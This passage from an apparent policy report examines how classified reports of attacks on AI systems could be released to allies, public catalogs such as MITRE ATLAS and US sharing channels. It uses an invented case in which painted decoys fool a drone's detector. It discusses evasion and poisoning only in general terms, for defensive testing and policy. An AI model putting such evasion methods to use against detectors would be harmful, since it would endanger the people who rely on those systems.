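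NATO depends on its members for most of what it knows about the battlefield, and each member decides what to contribute. A report released to NATO as a whole can reach people with the right clearance and a need to know in all 32 countries. A government that worries about leaks from one member will contribute only what it is willing to let that member see. It can send the rest directly to a few close allies.

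Combining reports restricts their release further, because the most cautious contributor can set the limit for the whole paper. Suppose ten countries contribute to a NATO paper on painted decoys, and somebody proposes giving it to a partner outside the alliance. Each country controls its own information, so all ten must agree before the full paper is released. If each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is about 35 per cent. The editors could remove the part that one country wants to protect, but that part may contain the only picture of the painted pattern.

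Some of NATO's own strategic advice also favours concealment. Kunertova recommends that the alliance deter attacks through ambiguity, by keeping its sensitive AI assets in a "black box" that adversaries cannot explain, as long as this does not erode accountability within NATO. A military that follows this advice will hesitate to describe its detectors' failures, even to allies. The workshop behind the study was unclassified, so participants could discuss likely attacks but not exchange secret reports of real ones.

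### The NATO team and the Five Eyes guidance

NATO's most direct link to a public catalog began in March 2023, when members of MITRE's ATLAS staff started an exploratory team on threats to AI. Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville led the team, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*. An exploratory team lasts a year and needs the support of at least two member nations. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the proposals for this team and a sister team on adopting AI. The aims included sharing protected threat intelligence and data on vulnerabilities, and developing red-team exercises.

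Liaghati said in DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance 'exploratory teams'* that the team was building examples around NATO's own uses of AI, based on attacks that had happened to companies and governments. An early priority was finding better ways to share threat intelligence across the alliance and between large companies. Executives at Microsoft and Google had told Liaghati that they could not just call a competitor to describe a serious flaw that probably affected both companies. Sharing is therefore difficult even when no government has classified the information.

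The team hoped to become a research task group, a more formal body that works for about three years, and it probably did. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, a list of work under the same NATO panel, includes a task group called "AI Assurance & Security" that runs from 2024 to 2027. The name and dates fit, although the list does not mention the earlier team. A second group is studying defences against adversarial attacks on machine learning over the same years, and a specialists' meeting on AI vulnerabilities in military applications is due in 2026–2027.

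NATO also held a symposium on AI security for military systems in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025. The NATO S&T Journal invited selected contributors to expand their papers for an open-access issue planned for autumn 2026, and made them responsible for having the papers cleared for public release. This gives military research a route to the public, and the editors suggested new experiments among other additions. But an author who had tested the invented pattern would have to leave out the result if it was still Secret. The team, the task groups and the symposium show that allies are working together on the problem, but not that an ally has used them to pass on details of an attack seen in combat.

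MITRE's effort to collect incidents has advanced further among companies. In October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies, it launched AI Incident Sharing, a scheme for reporting attacks and accidents quickly and with protection. A foreign air force would still need its own government's permission to contribute.

In April 2024 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which covers topics such as protecting a model's weights and testing it before use. In May 2025 several of the same agencies issued guidance on AI data, including the risk of poisoning. Both documents are unclassified, so companies and countries outside the partnership can read them. Their advice is also general. A drone manufacturer could learn from it to check where its training pictures came from, but not which pattern an opponent has been painting.

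More recent joint warnings have focused on attackers' use of AI rather than on attacks against military detectors. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports a Five Eyes warning that the most advanced AI could speed up both cyberattacks and defence against them. The five governments may well share much more in secret, and public guidance would be a poor measure of that exchange.

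### Ukraine's battlefield data

Allies can get battlefield data from Ukraine without first needing an American classification decision. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could use the data to train drone software. The defence ministry's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine already uses these images to train models that find ground and air targets in DELTA, its battlefield management system.

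The US classification order does not apply to footage that stays under Ukrainian control, so a company from an allied country can train a detector on pictures of real Russian vehicles without asking an American disclosure officer. The order would apply to a report that Ukraine gave the US government in confidence, because it also protects information from foreign governments.

Ukraine sets its own strict terms. Partners train their models on a platform run by the ministry, without direct access to the sensitive databases. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that partners cannot take the videos away and that Kyiv can change or withdraw their permission. This keeps partners coming back for new data. *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, from CEPA, a research institute on European policy, describes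 how allies bring their algorithms and Ukraine provides experience that no laboratory can copy. In return, Ukraine expects faster progress on its own autonomous weapons.

The offer could be more useful to a detector maker than a written warning. If the footage includes decoys that Ukrainian operators have labelled correctly, a model can learn to reject them. But training on a decoy does not create a record of an attack. The developer may never learn which pattern fooled an earlier model, or how often, and cannot take the pictures away for a catalog. In its announcement, the ministry did not say whether partners may publish the failures they find.

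Restricted access also creates a security problem for the partner. An army that trains a model on another country's data should check the data for wrong labels and signs of poisoning, but checking is harder if it cannot inspect the databases freely. It would have to rely on Ukraine's checks or test the finished model on images from other sources.

Steckler and Winter-Levy note that battlefield data also loses value as a conflict changes, and that the United States and Israel have considerable combat data of their own. They argue that the American and Israeli data cannot replace Ukraine's, because much of it comes from overhead surveillance and from operations against weaker opponents. This seems right for small drones over a front line, but it is less clear for the invented case, where the camera looks straight down from 1,500 metres.

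NATO and Ukraine also have a Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025 to study Russia's war and apply what Ukraine has learned. Its work covers the whole war, not only AI. A Ukrainian report on a painted decoy could reach many allies through the centre, but Ukraine would first have to agree to share it, and publishing it more widely would need further permission.

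### The precedent of radar-signal databases

Armed forces have shared information about deceptive and changing signals for decades. An aircraft's radar warning receiver identifies a threat by comparing an incoming signal with a library of known radars. Each entry gives measurements such as the radar's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. NATO members contribute to the alliance's common emitter database, and the United States has a larger system for collecting such data and reprogramming its equipment. The detailed records are classified, so allies share them through secure channels rather than a public database like ATLAS.

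The US Air Force tries to complete urgent and emergency reprogramming much faster than routine changes. Before an ally can benefit from an update, someone has to release the new measurement, and the ally's engineers have to add it to their own library and check that the receiver doesn't confuse the signal with another. A shared database speeds up the release because governments have already agreed on its format and on who may read it, so a disclosure officer doesn't have to decide from scratch whether allies may have facts such as pulse lengths.

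Governments could copy this arrangement for attacks on AI by agreeing on a standard record, releasing it by default to a named group of allies and using a faster procedure when an attack was under way. The record could also follow the division used in electronic warfare, where allies can share what an enemy radar transmits while each keeps secret how well its own jammer works against that radar. For the decoys, allies would share the pattern, the object under it and the conditions in which it was photographed, but each country would keep its own detector's error rate secret.

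The comparison fails because a radar signal is a property of the opponent's equipment, whereas the invented failure depends on both the opponent's paint and the American model. Any two working receivers should measure roughly the same pulse length from the same radar, but detectors trained on different pictures may respond quite differently to the same decoy. One might classify 18 of 24 patterned decoys as launchers, and another only 2. The transferability that Alhajjar describes makes the American result a good reason for allies to test the pattern, but they cannot predict from it how their own detectors will respond.

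It is also harder to decide what belongs in the database. An opponent has a limited number of radar types, and every one is worth recording, but the number of patterns that someone could paint on plywood is practically unlimited. Allies would want to know which patterns have fooled a detector, but that is the information each government most wants to protect. A possible compromise is an entry stating that a pattern has worked against at least one allied model, without giving the country, the model or the success rate. With only a few countries flying drones in the area, though, an opponent who stole the database might guess whose detector had failed.

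An ally can add a radar to a library by changing one entry, but each ally would have to retrain its own detector to resist a new pattern. If retraining took six months, as in Schuyler Moore's example, the detector would stay exposed for about that long even if a database delivered the pattern within a day. In the meantime, crews could use the database entry to learn to recognise the painted pattern themselves.

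## Writing a version for public catalogs

A warning to an ally can stay Secret, but an entry in a public catalog has to be safe for the opponent to read. Before any part of the invented case can go into ATLAS, officials have to confirm that the text is unclassified, check that it contains no controlled unclassified information, and approve it for public release. Even a blog post about MITRE's AI programme, Sundar's *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (2025), carries a release approval and a document number.

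### Making a secret fact public

A writer can remove the facts that identify the system, describe the method more generally, find a public source for a classified fact, reproduce the effect on an unclassified model, or ask for declassification.

Removing identifying facts works well for ordinary cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) describes Automated Indicator Sharing, a government programme that sends warnings directly between computers. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The programme can distribute an indicator that came from a classified operation if the indicator itself is unclassified. A company can then block the address without knowing who found it or how.

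The secret is harder to remove from the drone report, because a tester needs to know both the pattern and that it works, and the fact that it works is secret. Deleting the drone's name, the model version and the dates would hide the aircraft's identity from most readers, but not from the opponent, who knows where the decoys stood and probably knows whose drones fly there.

A more general description avoids the problem by leaving out the specific pattern. "Painted patterns can make aerial detectors report the wrong type of vehicle" describes no particular drone, so it would be hard to classify as secret. The sentence adds only the paint and the view from above to ATLAS's existing entry on evading a model, but these details are still useful because the planner who consulted that entry found nothing about either.

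Schuyler Moore's unclassified example, tyres placed on aircraft wings, came from open sources. A catalog editor could write an entry today from the satellite photographs and Moore's remark without seeing a secret file. An analyst who has read the secret report has less freedom. If photographs of the decoys in the invented example appeared on social media, the analyst could not publicly confirm that the decoys had fooled the drone, because a leak does not declassify anything. Even recommending one news article out of a hundred can confirm what it reports, if readers know that the analyst has seen the classified version. It is safer for an editor without a clearance to find the source and write the entry.

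If an unclassified laboratory reproduces the effect, the public entry will have its own evidence. The laboratory could train an openly available detector on public aerial pictures, then photograph a plywood truck from above with and without paint. US rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, or about 120 metres. The same camera at 1,500 metres would record only 8 per cent as many pixels per metre of ground, so the laboratory could shrink its pictures to match, although this would not reproduce the haze. An instruction to simulate exactly 1,500 metres would reveal the military drone's height, so the laboratory should cover a range, such as 500 to 3,000 metres.

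Choosing the pattern is more delicate. If the laboratory copied the opponent's pattern and published the result, the opponent would recognise the pattern and learn that the Americans had noticed it. The opponent would also learn how well the pattern works on an open detector, which would hint at how well it works on others. The laboratory could instead design ten new patterns of the same general kind. But if none of them fooled the open detector, the published result could wrongly reassure readers, and the officials who knew about the 18 decoys could not correct them.

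Only declassification can put "18 of 24" itself into the catalog. The official who classified the figure can declassify it, as can a successor, a supervisor with the right authority or someone with delegated declassification authority. The obvious time is after version 3 is retired. In exceptional cases, Executive Order 13526 also lets a senior official release the figure earlier if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. A pattern that also blinded the cameras of civilian cars might qualify.

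These methods work best in sequence. Within months, the air force could support a general entry based on laboratory work, then add the real figures years later, once they no longer help the opponent.

### The invented case at three levels

The table shows how the invented report might read at each level. The public version assumes that a laboratory has fooled an open detector.

| Version | Text | What it loses |
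|---|---|---|
| Secret | "Vehicle detector version 3 on a surveillance drone labelled 18 of 24 patterned decoys and 2 of 24 plain decoys as missile launchers. Daylight colour camera pointing straight down; 1,500 metres; clear weather, late morning, dry farmland. Pattern, pictures and confidence scores attached. Suspected evasion; no captured order or intercepted message." | No facts, but nearly all its possible readers |
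| Controlled unclassified | "Makers of aerial vehicle detectors should test the attached pattern. Photograph a truck-sized object from directly above in daylight, with the pattern and without it, at 500 to 3,000 metres. Compare how often the detector reports a missile launcher." | The drone and model version, both error rates, the original pictures, the exact conditions, and the fact that an opponent used the pattern |
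| Public | "A painted pattern on a ground object can make a detector that looks from above report the wrong type of vehicle. A laboratory has shown this with an openly available detector. Test objects with and without patterns at several heights and in different light." | Everything missing from the controlled version, plus the opponent's pattern and the mention of missile launchers |

The controlled version can be used only if an official finds every fact in it unclassified and the text fits a recognised category, probably technical information with a military use. The attached pattern makes the outcome uncertain, because asking manufacturers to test one particular pattern implies a reason for testing it. An official could decide that the request reveals the secret result, and the text would then have to stay Secret or go out without the pattern.

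### Whether a tester can still build the test

With the controlled version, a tester can repeat the important comparison, even without the American error rates.

The public version supports the same kind of test, but the tester has to supply the patterns. If one pattern in 50 fools a given detector, a tester who tries patterns at random would need about 150 for a 95 per cent chance of including one that works. Software can easily paste 150 patterns onto existing pictures, but building 150 plywood trucks would be impractical. A manufacturer with full access to its own model can do better by using software to search for patterns that defeat it. This search may find a pattern that fools the model more effectively than the opponent's paint, so a well-equipped manufacturer loses less from the public rewrite than a small buyer that can only feed pictures into a finished product.

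Both the controlled and public versions omit the fact that an opponent has used the pattern in the field. A planner with 40 possible attacks to consider and money to test ten would want to know that. The maturity label in ATLAS could show it, but laboratory work alone supports only "Feasible". An editor with a clearance could not choose "Realized" based on the secret report, because that would reveal what officials had removed from the text, and readers would have no incident to check the label against. The planner may therefore give a low priority to an attack that opponents are already using.

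### Whether an opponent can trace the entry

A stranger who read the public version could not tell that it began with a drone. The opponent might, because it knows what it painted, where and when. If it tried a dozen kinds of deception that month, it would learn little from a general entry about paint. But if it tried only patterned decoys, and the entry appeared a week later under the name of an air force laboratory, it could make a good guess at where the entry came from.

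Publishing the entry months later, among other updates, would weaken the connection. Leaving out the sponsor would too, although readers reasonably want to know who paid for the research. Officials could also test the draft by giving it to someone who knows what the opponent knows but has not read the secret report. If that person can name the aircraft, the draft needs revision. The tester should also see earlier public entries, because several entries that are harmless on their own may together describe one detector.

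### MITRE's incident scheme and the JCDC playbook

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is the best existing channel for the public version. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and the submitter's organisation is then considered for membership in a trusted community that receives protected, anonymised data. The scheme also accepts accidents, so the crew would not have to establish intent before submitting.

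The anonymised data from a submission go to the trusted community, and the wider public sees only what MITRE later chooses to add to ATLAS. Sundar set out plans for 2025 to collect data from real-world observations and turn the findings into structured ATLAS updates. The plans also called for vulnerability reports that others can verify and reproduce. A report could not meet that standard if officials had reduced it to a sentence without evidence, though a laboratory result on an open detector could.

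The 16 organisations that MITRE listed as collaborators in 2024 include banks, a hospital company, Microsoft, Intel and several security firms. None is an armed force, although one, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, does a lot of military work. An air force could still use the public form, but it would have to clear its text for release first, because it should not send classified details through an unclassified website for MITRE to remove.

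The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* describes another way to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA released it in January 2025 for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how the information they share is protected and what CISA does after receiving it.

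That scope is wide enough to include a report of a fooled detector. Reports go to partners rather than the whole public, so this could be a sensible place for the controlled version. But the process is voluntary, and a detector maker outside the partnership might never see the warning.

### Federal instructions to share AI weaknesses

On 6 June 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which gave the heads of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community until 1 November 2025 to add AI software vulnerabilities and compromises to their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities. The work was to include tracking and reporting incidents and sharing indicators of compromise for AI systems, such as an altered model file that suggests someone has broken in.

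The order does not name the recipients, so an agency could comply by sharing only with other agencies. It also does not require anyone to declassify anything. Its wording fits a poisoned training set better than a painted decoy, because the decoy leaves no trace in the drone's software.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that federal agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with the private sector, as appropriate, through existing channels. It also asks the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information as they carry out Executive Order 14306. The first recommendation is the closest match to the decoy problem in either document, because it covers sharing what agencies know with companies. But the plan only recommends actions, and "as appropriate" lets officials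 withhold a finding classified Secret.

The plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in industries such as water, finance and healthcare already use such centres to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first for a technology instead of an industry. It is meant to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, probably including vulnerabilities in AI models. An attack on a military detector could therefore be relevant, at least if the same weakness affected cameras at a power station.

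In February 2026 the plan for the centre was still a draft. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described a "pre-decisional memo" in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no timeline and said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Nobody appears to have announced the centre's opening since, so the decoy report cannot go there yet and the rules for military contributions remain unknown.

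### What Gold Eagle covers

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which became Gold Eagle. Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, discovers and validates them, and organises repairs and the distribution of patches. The "AI" in the name refers mostly to the use of AI to find these flaws. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials planned to search for them with advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

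The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as centralising information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". That phrase could include a painted pattern, but the order's text does not support that reading. The agency's instructions also support the narrower reading. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle processes AI-enabled vulnerability reports and discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform from Carnegie Mellon University. People with traditional vulnerability reports should keep using VINCE directly, and those with an active incident should use the existing incident channels.

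The table applies these descriptions to four reports. The answers for MITRE and the JCDC are interpretations of broad wording.

| Report | Gold Eagle | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | JCDC playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool finds a memory bug in a model-serving library | Yes | Only if it led to an attack or accident | Yes |
| An engineer finds a backdoor in an open vehicle detector | Doubtful; the model may count as software, but there may be no patch | Yes, if the backdoor caused an incident | Yes |
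| A painted pattern fools a drone's detector | Almost certainly not | Yes | Probably |
| An AI agent breaks into a hospital's network | Only the software flaw it used | Possibly | Possibly |

The painted pattern fails for a practical reason as well as a textual one. Gold Eagle exists to distribute patches to the people who need them, and the detector's maker has no patch until it retrains the model.

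Officials might also hesitate to send anything sensitive. When the initiative launched in July, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

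Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 will produce more secret results about AI. It calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with officials sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". These tests measure what a model can do to other computers, so they would not cover a detector's weakness to paint. *Policy Pulse* contrasts this approach with that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which publishes comparable results with the model's name and score. It also criticizes the order for providing no way for findings to reach defenders. That criticism is weaker now that Gold Eagle discloses software flaws through VINCE, but it still holds for other weaknesses.

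National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from the same week, may matter more for attacks on models. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information and joint testing. A joint test would let officials examine a company's model for a weakness without publishing what led them to look for it. This would help the companies that take part, but outside testers would learn nothing unless someone published the results.

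At its meeting on 12 November, the White House's AI task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, but adopted no rule, according to a Reuters account relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Attacks that use AI are a different problem from attacks on AI systems, and a report about an attacker using AI to break into a bank would not tell a drone maker how to protect its detector.

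### The law on sharing classified indicators

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains the clearest legal provisions for moving secret warnings outward. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires four officials, including the Secretary of Defense, to develop procedures for the government's side of the exchange. The procedures must promote timely sharing of:

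- classified indicators with companies and agencies whose representatives have suitable clearances;
- information that the government may declassify and share at an unclassified level;
- unclassified indicators, including controlled ones, with companies or, if appropriate, the public.

The three versions of the decoy report fit this scheme. Cleared engineers at another detector maker could receive the Secret version, uncleared engineers the controlled one, and everybody the public one. Sharing must still protect classified information and intelligence sources and methods. The act requires agencies to have a procedure for declassified warnings, but it does not oblige an official to declassify the figure "18 of 24".

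It is also doubtful that the report contains an indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) includes among indicators information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one, but it defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may harm the system or its information. Painting plywood in a field is not obviously such an action. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the paint acts through the drone's camera and corrupts the information that the detector processes, though the drafters seem to have had computer networks in mind.

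Data poisoning fits the act's definitions much better, since someone who changes labels on a server acts on an information system and damages its data. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to widen its definitions. A short amendment naming attacks on learned models, including physical ones, would settle the doubt about the decoys.

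Another provision could help if the opponent had broken into the manufacturer's network to poison the training pictures. Some defence contractors must report network break-ins to the Pentagon, and the law limits what it may pass on from those reports. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense authorise sharing indicators despite one of those limits. Other manufacturers could then check their own data for them.

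As of 5 December 2026, the act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that it lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 and for several days in early 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

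A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version would extend the act for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long extension to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. Administration officials have asked for a plain extension.

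A lapse would affect companies more directly than the air force. The act protects companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they share threat information, and without it a detector maker's lawyers might advise against reporting a failure. The air force can send a warning without that protection, but it needs permission under the classification rules to release the facts, which would be just as hard to get after a lapse.

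### Whether a military case has taken this route

There is no public evidence that a classified military report of an attack on AI has become an entry in ATLAS or passed through MITRE's incident scheme, the JCDC or Gold Eagle. It may have happened without leaving such evidence, because a successful rewrite would look like ordinary research. MITRE removes the names of contributors, and a laboratory that reproduced a secret result would have good reason not to mention where the idea came from.

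Some evidence could come from the act's oversight reports. Under the U.S. Code, these reports must cover whether agencies have properly classified indicators and how many clearances were granted for sharing. They could also include the number of classified reports of attacks on learned models that agencies rewrote for release, and the number they refused. An annual total covering all the armed forces would reveal nothing about a particular drone, unless the total was very small.

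## Planning tests with classified annexes

The public version of the invented report leaves out the facts testers most want. A government can still share those facts with some testers by putting them in a classified annex, a secret part attached to a document whose main text is public or less restricted. The ATLAS catalog would stay public, and testers with a clearance and a need to know could also read the annex. Nobody has announced such an annex to ATLAS, but US officials already use classified annexes in test plans, budgets and reports to Congress.

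### How a secret threat reaches a test plan

A US weapons programme normally plans its tests from a threat assessment, not from individual battlefield reports. Intelligence analysts write this assessment, called a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, specifically for the programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates the reports for the largest programmes, and the armed services' intelligence organisations validate most of the others. Validation means that other analysts have checked the assessment against the available intelligence, so a validated threat may not have been tried against the weapon.

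The invented decoys might reach a test in these steps:

1. The squadron's intelligence staff send the Secret report to the analysts who follow that opponent's methods of deception.
2. The analysts compare it with other reports and decide whether to include painted decoys in the drone's threat report.
3. The drone's test team, which brings together testers, engineers and the programme office, ranks the threats by the risk to the mission and chooses which to test.
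4. The team summarises the threat in the programme's test strategy, cites the threat report and puts the secret details in an annex. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) governs this document.
5. Testers use the annex to write a detailed plan that specifies the paint, the camera, the height and the number of decoys.
6. The results go to the programme office, and also to the analysts if they affect the threat assessment.

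The second step is probably the slowest. Analysts may hesitate to change a threat report over one incident graded "suspected", and the team could finish its strategy before they decide. A programme can shorten the wait by listing in advance the enemy capabilities that would undermine its system, which the Pentagon calls critical intelligence parameters. If the drone programme had listed decoys designed to fool aerial detectors, the analysts would know to alert it when the report arrived.

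### What the test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, in which a separate agency checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. Survivability tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", and testers must consider attacks on the system's sensors, data and model. The manual also covers special access programmes, where even people with Top Secret clearances need separate approval to see the secrets. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

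A programme could meet the evasion requirement with a pattern from a research paper, but that might be a poor test. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that academic attacks on AI are often removed from operational considerations and may fail in the real world. A detector that resisted a weak laboratory pattern could still mistake the invented decoys for launchers. With an annex, testers could start from a pattern that has worked and test it under the same conditions.

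Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories also describe how engineers compress a model to run on a small device, and how an attacker can exploit the compression. According to the manual, testers should also consider the effects of compression. The annex should therefore record whether the 18 errors came from a compressed model on the drone or a full-sized one on the ground.

The manual's rules on data make the detector harder to repair. Developers and testers share an ordinary test dataset, but the testers also keep an independent one that developers never see. It must share no pictures with the training data, so that the detector can't score well by memorizing them. If the testers put all 24 pictures of patterned decoys in the independent set, the developers can't train on any of them, even if every developer has a Secret clearance.

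Dividing the 24 pictures between developers and testers would leave too few for a reliable test. If the repaired detector labelled all 12 of the testers' pictures correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take about 59 pictures of separate decoys, all labelled correctly. A better plan would be to give the developers a drawing of the pattern and have both sides photograph new decoys. The testers should also withhold some variations in colour and layout, because the opponent can repaint its decoys.

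Secret cases are also useful before the final tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, argues in the introduction to its fiscal year 2024 annual report that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test complex AI models. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development and includes adversarial testing among its methods. But contractors do much of the work at that stage, and many may not have access to the annex.

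### Choices in designing an annex

Officials have to decide whether the public catalog should mention the annex. Without a mention, a cleared tester in another programme may never ask for it, but the opponent may learn from a mention where the secret cases are. A mark that appeared beside a narrow entry on painted decoys soon after the drone's flights would reveal a lot, while the same mark beside a broad entry like Evade AI Model would reveal less.

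A single notice at the front of the catalog would be safer. It could state that classified supplements exist for some techniques and name the office that holds them. Congress already refers to a secret schedule of spending in its public intelligence laws, and the public charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process mentions its classified Annex C.

The two parts should use the same technique numbers, because people use the same words differently. In the manual's glossary, "extraction" means using AI to retrieve information from data. Smith and Ingram describe model extraction as copying a model's functions or parameters, or taking its training data. A tester who read only the word could prepare the wrong attack. The annex can cite the public number without the catalog linking back to the annex, and it should give the catalog's version in case MITRE later divides or renames the technique.

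MITRE can keep the public part current, but a government office must be responsible for the annex, since only officials can decide what is secret and when to release it. That office also needs a rule for conflicting versions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* provides a simple one, under which the annex agreed by the House and Senate committees supersedes the classified direction in their two earlier annexes. A test annex could similarly state which supplement it replaces, so that nobody prepares a test from an old drawing.

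A contractor needs a facility clearance as well as cleared engineers, and its contract must allow access to classified information and specify how to protect it. Arranging the clearance and contract terms after the detector has failed a test could take months. The manual requires test organisations to help shape contracts so that they can see the developer's models and training data. A programme that plans to use an annex should also arrange for at least a few of the people who train the model to see it.

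### The invented case in two parts

The table shows how the invented case could appear. ATLAS's real entry would stay unchanged, and the supplement is imaginary.

| Item | Public catalog | Secret supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Number | AML.T0015, Evade AI Model | Supplement 1 to AML.T0015, with the catalog version |
| Pattern | None | Drawing, paint colours and size; pictures of all 24 patterned decoys |
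| Sensor | None | Daylight colour camera pointing straight down from 1,500 metres |
| Error rate | None | Detector version 3: 18 of 24 patterned decoys and 2 of 24 plain ones |
| Strength of evidence | "Realized" for the technique as a whole | "Suspected" for this case; no blind test with people |
| Review | MITRE's normal updates | When version 4 enters service, or after one year |

A planner with access to the annex could order 60 patterned decoys and 60 plain ones, photograph them from the recorded height and compare version 4's error rates on the two groups. The plain decoys are essential for telling whether the paint causes the errors. If version 4 mislabelled 10 per cent of both groups, the detector would still make mistakes, but the paint would no longer matter much.

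If the supplement marks each row separately, officials can release or declassify one row without the others.

### How an annex can fail

A classified annex is of little use if the people who train the model cannot read it. The usual sign of this problem is a detector that passes every test its developers run, fails the government's secret test, and fails in the same way after retraining. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that many research methods for testing AI are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it, a separation that secrecy widens.

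A programme can check for the problem before the test by comparing the annex's access list with the names of the people who choose training pictures. If no name appears on both, one of those people needs a clearance or the developers need a less restricted version of the annex. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends early and continuing dialogue between programme offices, testers and operators, and mentions sharing adversarial threat models. That dialogue would be most useful while engineers are still collecting pictures.

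The public and secret parts can also become inconsistent. MITRE updates ATLAS several times a year, so an annex that officials review annually could fall several versions behind. Signs of this include a technique number that no longer matches its description, or an error rate for version 3 in a plan to test version 5. The old rate may be too high because engineers have fixed the weakness, or too low because a new model has made it worse. The manual requires test plans to track versions of both data and models, which helps the annex's owner find outdated entries.

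Sometimes the test works but its results are too highly classified to guide a repair. Suppose the intelligence on the paint came from a Top Secret source, and the testers put it in the same report as the results. Engineers with Secret clearances might then be told only "failed evasion test". They could retrain the detector on more pictures of trucks and mark the problem as fixed without reproducing the error. Repeated repairs with no example attached are a sign of this problem.

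Testers can reduce the risk by agreeing before the test what a separate repair note may contain. In the note, they could ask the engineers to add pictures of vehicles with high-contrast paint, without mentioning the opponent or the success rate. If the engineers need the original pictures, they also need secure computers to train on, and the retrained model may also have to be kept secret. Members of the House have recognised parts of this problem. Their intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026 included a section on harmonising policies for training AI on classified data, and a defence bill for 2027 would provide for planning better AI computing for Top Secret and special access networks.

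Allies without the annex can test only against the public part. An ally might report that it has tested its detector against AML.T0015 when it has used only its own patterns. If one pattern in 50 fools that detector, trying ten at random gives only about an 18 per cent chance of including one that works. The detector could then pass the ally's national test, and the failure might not show until it mislabels the American decoys in a joint exercise. Test records should therefore state whether the tester used the annex, because a shared number can wrongly suggest that both countries ran the same test.

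### Restricted reports and the AI security laws

For fiscal year 2021, DOT&E prepared a controlled unclassified edition of its annual report on test results, with more detail on some weapons than the public edition. Such an edition could reach engineers who would never see a Secret annex, though it could not include the figure "18 of 24".

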